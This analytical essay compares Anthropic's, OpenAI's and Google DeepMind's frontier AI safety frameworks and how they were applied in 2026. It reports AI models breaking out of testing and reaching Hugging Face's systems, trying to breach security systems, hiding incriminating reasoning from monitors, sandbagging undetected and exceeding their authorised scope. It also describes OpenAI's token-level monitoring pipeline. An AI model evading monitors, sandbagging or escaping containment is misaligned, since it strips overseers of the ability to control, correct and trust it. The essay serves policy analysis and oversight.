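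These reports follow a schedule, so Anthropic doesn't have to publish one before releasing a model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. For an internal model, the discussion is due within 30 days after the company determines that the model is risky enough to require one, and staff may have used the model for weeks by then.

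The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision, but if they go ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The rewrite is stricter on this point than version 2.2, which gave the Trust no such veto.

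Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches the threshold for automated AI research, and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they cannot block a release. They receive a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including comments on the redactions, within 30 days.

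### When Anthropic would still delay a model

A second appendix contains what remains of the promise to pause. It describes three situations, and Anthropic commits to a delay in only two of them.

In the first case, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the risk is as high as before.

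In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' protections, and will delay until it can do so.

The remaining clause applies when a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. In that case, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

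Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race if at least one competitor is careless, or if it can't tell whether its competitors are careful. The policy's introduction describes the first situation as likely enough to prepare for. The weapons thresholds don't trigger a delay either, because "highly capable" refers for now only to AI research. A model could therefore reach CB-2 without triggering either commitment.

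The second commitment is still logically sound, as the earlier example of two developers shows. If A will delay whenever B delays and release whenever B releases, B can expect 6 from delaying and 0 from releasing, so B delays without any inspector or fine. But A has to be able to see what B is doing. Anthropic requires strong evidence about all its competitors before it will delay on this ground, so one secretive company is enough to free it from the commitment. An outside body that verified everyone's safeguards could supply that evidence, and the commitment would then apply much more often.

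### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic published its reasons with the new policy. It counted as successes that the old policy had pushed its staff to build better classifiers, that ASL-3 had proved affordable, and that other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and it said this had mostly not happened.

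One problem was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, but passing didn't establish whether they had crossed it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial finishes.

The other problem was that a single company might not be able to implement the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that SL5 security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but it thought this would violate the spirit of the policy. Because the US government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety, Anthropic did not expect governments to step in soon.

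On its own, the first reason is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had already used the precautionary rule in version 2.0 to handle an ambiguous case in May 2025. Ambiguity made it hard to convince other people, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from protecting its own models. The SL5 example also goes beyond the new recommendations, which call for only about SL4 security even for the most dangerous models.

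The two reasons are stronger together. When safeguards are easy to implement, a company can adopt them without proof of danger. But if it cannot build them, a rule requiring them could force it to stop work indefinitely because of an inconclusive test, while its rivals continue. Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace of development, and that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

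### Whether Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The rewrite revives the 2025 accusation of backpedalling in a more serious form, because the promise at stake is the one to stop.

The texts support the claim that Anthropic gave up a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins with a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 has no such general commitment, and Anthropic presents the change as deliberate. But Anthropic slightly overstates how firm the old promise was. It describes the old policy as binding regardless of what other developers did, although version 2.0 had already added an exception for cases where rivals were less careful.

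Anthropic responded to some of the criticism in version 3.1, issued in April. It explained that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and it added to the appendix that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applied. This statement of intent may be sincere, but every company is free to pause. A promise is useful because it lets other people predict what the company will do when pausing is expensive.

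Anthropic openly said that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher safety levels. That is better than quietly missing a requirement, but critics complain that Anthropic removed the requirement before anyone could see whether it would comply.

### Redrawing the thresholds

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July. Version 3.2, in late April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, public or private. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Without these powers, outside review would be compulsory only if Anthropic itself found that a model was highly capable.

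The threshold for automated AI research changed twice. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the measure it had used for AI R&D-5, two years of progress in one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant doubling the pace at which AI systems improve, which is much harder because doubling productivity does not usually double progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would have without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI helped much. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase,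 and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

The second comparison, with the earlier pace of progress, can decide whether the threshold is met. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year and would now improve by only 5 without AI help, but AI help keeps the pace at 10. That is twice the pace without AI help but no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic includes this comparison because it wants to detect a process in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and gains that only offset a slowdown may never lead to one.

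Version 3.3, released in May, redefined the CB-2 threshold. Under the February version, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the new definition, the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team with recent PhDs would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19.

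Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes this as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, but the change looks more substantial than that. A model that saves such a team a year of work without replacing the specialist could have crossed the February threshold but does not cross the May one. A model that replaces the specialist now crosses the threshold even if the weapon would be no worse than COVID-19. The new version is easier to apply because testers can compare a model with a kind of expert, whereas "significantly help" had no natural cutoff.

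Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which cover Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 among others, treat its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so those models require protections of ASL-3 strength. Reaching CB-2 would change those protections less than one might expect, because Anthropic's plan for CB-2 starts from the same strength. It would have more effect on what Anthropic must disclose, since the next Risk Report would have to discuss whether the company meets its recommendations for the rest of the industry.

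### What the Risk Reports and their reviewers revealed

In its first Risk Report, published in February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk may still have been very low. METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May, the second reflecting changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The review was a trial run, and no rule required Anthropic to submit to it.

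The August report ran to 186 pages and covered the period up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its estimate for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models had become too capable for its best tests. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, which is a weak check because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

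The most damaging disclosure concerned the ASL-3 safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the weapons classifiers had not covered the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap began the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. Anyone relying on the launch announcement would have thought the safeguards were complete, and outsiders could not easily have found out otherwise. The blogger thezvi had doubted that risk reports would be useful, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose.

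Two later reviews by METR show how much an external review depends on the terms the reviewer works under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing, though readers know this only because METR said so.

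METR had far better access for its work on the pace of research, including unpublished data and interviews with staff. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, which was accurate but hid how close the company was to its own limit. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

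METR's broader study estimated that the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they exaggerated several times over, the distinction Anthropic drew in version 3.1 between productivity and progress made a great difference. Staff would already have passed a threshold of doubled productivity, but METR's interval leaves open whether progress has doubled.

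Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but it will apply to inspections of any frontier company, so the public will often have to trust the inspector's conclusion.

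### The threshold Anthropic declared met

The new policy was first tested while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November, the company warned investors that it might "imminently meet" the automated-research threshold, and on 10 November it declared in a further filing that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

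Acting on a forecast is sensible here because test scores reveal faster research only months after the work was done, and Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had missed such an acceleration before. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

The policy also leaves it unclear what follows from Anthropic's declaration that a threshold had been met. The company's own plan applies, including its security research, logs and stronger checks on models. But compulsory outside review and the commitments to delay depend on a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic did not name any model that met the threshold. The commitments to delay also cover models it will "imminently develop", but they require clear or strong evidence about competitors as well. Anthropic told investors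 that it was still evaluating the implications.

Under version 2.2, the same facts would probably have forced Anthropic either to show that Mythos 5.2 was well short of the higher AI research threshold or to have at least ASL-4 security, which it had never defined. A judgment it called uncertain might not have been enough to show the former. The critics were right that the old promise was about to constrain the company. The episode also supports Anthropic's claim that it could not have kept the promise without stopping.

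Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, had accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself. Then, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had said in April that it would strongly consider this kind of step. Halting general release does not in itself stop Anthropic from training new models or using them in its own research, which is where the danger lies under the automated-research threshold.

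## OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Anthropic's November pause covered only general release. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets separate conditions for release and for development. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical, the level above, needs them during development. OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at Critical.

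### The four levels of 2023

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded every model low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and "model autonomy", which meant the ability to survive without human help, escape, or carry out AI research. In persuasion, for instance, a low-risk model could write nothing more convincing than a poor article, while a critical one could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

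Testers graded two versions of each model on the same tests, first one without safeguards, tuned to bring out the dangerous ability, and then one with safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. It planned to repeat the tests each time effective compute more than doubled, whereas Anthropic at that time waited for a fourfold increase.

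OpenAI illustrated the rules with a hypothetical case. Its staff find a better way of prompting models and forecast that a model still in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. They stop training it until they have safeguards that would keep it at High, and outside auditors confirm the result before training resumes.

### High and Critical

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no part in how staff applied the rules. A critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that these levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. The loss is greater for outsiders, who could once see a model move from Low to Medium and now see no change until it reaches High.

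OpenAI defines High abilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical abilities could plausibly create a "qualitatively new threat vector", a route to such harm that nobody has seen before. The framework applies the two levels to three "tracked categories". The cybersecurity row below mentions zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

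| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, for people with basic technical training to create known threats | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Developing zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devising and executing new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
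| AI self-improvement | The same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research scientist, or a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

These definitions are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI measures a model's help with weapons relative to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic uses those of 2023. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold increase unless the model is a superhuman researcher. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold for pace while remaining far below OpenAI's.

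At the High level, every category requires security controls to protect the model. The biological and cybersecurity categories also require safeguards against misuse before outside release. Only the cybersecurity category requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and these must be in place before large-scale use inside the company.

In all three categories, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The company had no such standard in 2025, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical post, pointed out this gap and expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

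The 2025 version also changed how staff decide whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI stopped rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed. A model that refuses every test question gets a low grade even if a determined user could still extract the answers. Staff now write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, an idea OpenAI credited partly to Anthropic. The Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could occur, the measures against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. This examines the safeguards better, but it replaces a grade with a judgment about whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

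### What moved between the versions

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity originally required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which perhaps no system will ever achieve. The 2025 version requires them only in "many" hardened systems, so a model reaches Critical sooner, and the 2025 thresholds are therefore not uniformly weaker.

In biology, by contrast, the Critical level became narrower. Under the 2023 version, a model was Critical if it could help anyone create a known threat. OpenAI has since removed that condition, so such a model would now count as High unless it met one of the other conditions for Critical.

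OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion by limiting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. It had also adopted five conditions for tracking a risk: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation that works slowly on public opinion would be unlikely to meet the last condition, so leaving it out is consistent, but the framework is therefore poorly suited to harms that build up over years.

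OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons, along with a model's ability to replicate itself, to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. It also added sandbagging to the list, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

### If a rival is less careful

If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming the release. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

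Suppose OpenAI normally requires 8 on an invented ten-point scale of protection, and a rival releases a comparable model at 3. The clause could allow OpenAI to drop to any point above 3. Two companies that both follow such a clause can't use it to undercut each other, since each has promised to stay above the other, but a careless third company lowers the minimum for both. The condition about overall risk offers limited protection against gradual increases in risk, because a second dangerous model may add little to the risk already created by the first.

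When OpenAI's staff judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. This provision is less conspicuous but may matter more, because a rival's careless release can influence an ordinary decision and the provision doesn't require OpenAI to announce it. OpenAI measures biological capability against the tools available in 2021, but the baseline it can use to judge safeguards changes as other companies release models.

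### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and it can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports on them, and the board can reverse them.

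The OpenAI board's power to overrule the chief executive is clearer than the power Anthropic gave its own board in 2025, when Anthropic had to tell the board about a release but did not need its consent. But a company's board can normally overrule its chief executive anyway, and OpenAI's board must first learn enough about a decision, through the committee or otherwise, to want to overrule it.

The 2023 version had kept the board more regularly informed, through a monthly report from a dedicated Preparedness team. It also promised independent audits of the test results and safety drills at least once a year. In 2025, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and called for outside testing of a model's abilities only where such testing was "available and feasible" and OpenAI judged that the release warranted it. The new text assigns the Preparedness team no formal duties. *OpenAI preparedness team*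 (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, a claim the company disputes.

### From ChatGPT agent to Astra

OpenAI began using the High level within months of the revision. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the level in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and treated the agent as High in that category as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the agent could help a novice in the way the definition describes. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

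In February 2026 OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose release led to a claim that the company had broken California law. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also High in cybersecurity.

Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI's staff had six months to prepare in the imaginary case of 2023, but now they were already working with a model that might have crossed the threshold.

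By 1 September the company had decided that it had. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) came partly from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because its training data might have included some of the test material, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

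Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into attacks that escaped the browser's protections and took full control of the operating system.

This is strong evidence of unusual ability, but it does not quite match the definition, because two kinds of hardened target are not "many". OpenAI had to extrapolate from the tests it described. It was right to do so, since waiting for proof across many critical systems would have left the model under weaker rules while it attacked those systems in tests. But another company with the same results and the same definition could have argued for High.

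### What Critical required in practice

OpenAI had to guard against both attackers who use Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. During development, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights and suspended internal work that did not meet the stricter rules. It also monitored everything Astra did with tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the monitoring works. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit in which a model produces text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which study the model's reasoning and actions. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. According to OpenAI,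 the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in twelve for separate classifiers and account monitoring to catch. Under the framework, staff must set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard. OpenAI announced the refusal rate but did not say what rate would have been too low.

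Another test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried.

OpenAI can release a model at its "Critical" level. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI planned to extend them later to people doing defensive work. Other customers got a version with stricter refusals, and the company warned them that its monitors might sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

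On the day of the launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules.

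This ability matters for any scheme based on levels, because a low score shows little if the model could have hidden its skill. The 2025 framework's answer is to find a way of testing that defeats sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on how capable the model is. The issue hardly affected Astra's cybersecurity grade, since the model was already at the top level. It is more serious for the other two categories and for later models.

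### Whether OpenAI kept its rule about Critical

OpenAI's rule was to halt development until it had specified what a Critical model needs. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It then continued smaller runs under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical, it restarted a large run for future versions of Astra. It did not publish the promised update to the framework before Astra reached that level.

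OpenAI can reasonably reply that its August announcements specified the new safeguards, and that the strict rule for Critical did not apply while the designation was still open. The pauses were real, and the company said they had caused great cost and delay. But OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and decided Astra had met it, all in less than four weeks. Outsiders had no earlier text to compare the result with. Anthropic had faced a similar problem with its undefined ASL-4 safeguards, and removed the requirement before a model could trigger it.

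### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI had not yet placed any model at Critical, so the framework's strictest rules for development were not in force. Astra was not involved. The High level focuses on release, and its safeguards against misalignment apply to large-scale use inside the company, which does not clearly include testing. Yet a test can be the most dangerous moment in a model's development, because good elicitation requires testers to remove protections before they know how dangerous the model is. To measure the full ability an attacker could extract, the framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available.

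Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of its best models and their large training runs, and left out some other work with tools.

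OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for customers at the time of the breach and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had reserved it for a later stage. A rule that ties safeguards to release tends to produce this result even when a company follows it faithfully.

On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access despite the stronger isolation. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

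The framework's thresholds did not require the 11-day halt, and no regulator ordered it. When OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits in November, it acknowledged that the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. In the earlier example of two developers, a company delays even without an inspector if an accident would hurt it badly enough. The breach may have given OpenAI a similar reason to pause, at least while it was still in the news.

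### A framework under revision

On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the breach, and that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI's own announcement described the change more mildly, as an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework.

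No new version seems to have appeared by late November. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include one, and the company's long account of its methods on 18 November describes new procedures without replacing the thresholds. The delay affects more than OpenAI's internal rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, and called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

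The main new procedure is the safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that the company issued on 29 September for reinforcement learning. A developer would have to address three things:

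- alignment training, including penalties for models that cheat to earn a reward and checks on whether they recognise that they are in a test
- containment, with repeated attempts by strong models to break out of the training environment
- monitoring, with an alarm that can pause a run automatically and records that nobody can alter afterwards

A safety case closes part of the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. A capability threshold requires action only once a model is near it, but a safety case requires staff to explain, before anyone has measured the finished model, why a training run will be safe whatever level the model reaches.

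It is unclear how binding the requirement is. In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The guidelines did not cover internal use or public release. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before outside release. It added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations. OpenAI has not published a rule on how strong a safety case must be, or who could reject one over the chief executive's objection.

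This brings OpenAI close to the approach Anthropic adopted in February 2026, when it replaced lists of required controls with strong arguments about risk. The similarity ought to make a shared standard easier to write. But someone would still need to judge the arguments, and a written argument about a training run contains far more commercially sensitive material than a test score.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

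OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September the press reported that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI later confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The deciding difference between the two models was how they behaved in alignment tests, not their capability level. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the framework has no higher level for a successor to reach.

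The levels still affected the decision indirectly. A Critical model requires safeguards against its own unauthorised actions, and good results in alignment tests are one way OpenAI can show that it has them. The same misbehaviour in a much weaker model might not have stopped a release. But the 2025 framework sets no pass mark for these tests and requires only "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception, so OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra without lowering any published threshold.

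## How Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI define dangerous capability

OpenAI's framework had no level for the misbehaviour that led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all tried to cover such behaviour, but they define danger differently. Google DeepMind defines it by what a model can do, and Meta by the disasters a model could help to cause. From August 2025 until June 2026, xAI defined it by scores on particular tests.

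### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, sets five Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To define each one, staff trace the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and identify the minimum capabilities the model would need. Version 3.1 also added two Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google does not define either term by a number of deaths or dollars.

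| Level | Ability that reaches it | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Helping attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Helping with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | 2+ |
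| AI research acceleration | Having already sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research automation | Doing all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |
| CBRN uplift (tracked) | Creating a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | None given |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understanding its situation and evading basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out its seriously undermining human control | None given |

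Anthropic and Google word their thresholds for automated research slightly differently, so a model that could replace all of a company's AI researchers at three times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first general release. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, and its "early warning evaluations" are meant to detect when a model reaches that threshold. The gap serves the same purpose as the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, but Google gives no figure for it. Google may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up.

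When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level, they may raise the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when a test has proved too easy, but outsiders would need to see the old and new thresholds to tell whether staff had corrected the threshold or suppressed a valid warning.

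For the two AI research levels, Google also relies on records of its own progress, because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research with a model. Attackers, however, might try harder than Google's testers to extract weapons knowledge. The argument is good, but it means that the best evidence, Google's own records, is also the hardest for outsiders to obtain.

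### Separate rules for theft and misuse

Google's security levels follow the goals of RAND's scale for protecting model weights, but not its detailed list of controls. Google added Level 2+, which builds on RAND's second level with defences such as background checks and simulated break-ins, aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

These levels are recommendations, and Google can accept weaker security if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It recommends level 4 for a model that automates AI research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt that level. Anthropic took much the same position in its February rewrite.

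Under Google's separate procedure for misuse safeguards, staff must write a safety case before a model at a critical level goes on general release, and an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, this requirement applies only to use outside the company. For the AI research levels, it also applies to high-risk internal use, such as building security systems. Neither rule covers further development, so they probably wouldn't apply to a breach during testing, like OpenAI's at Hugging Face.

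Google measures misuse abilities against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But when staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they may consider that a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Risk creep can therefore return at this second step, as it can at OpenAI.

### Manipulation and misalignment

Google DeepMind (2025) added the manipulation level in September of that year, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Google observed that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself, but it kept the category and used these points only to argue against very costly security.

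Google DeepMind's treatment of misalignment has changed more between versions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) already dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims of its own. Version 3.0 had separate critical levels for misalignment, which version 3.1 replaced with the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

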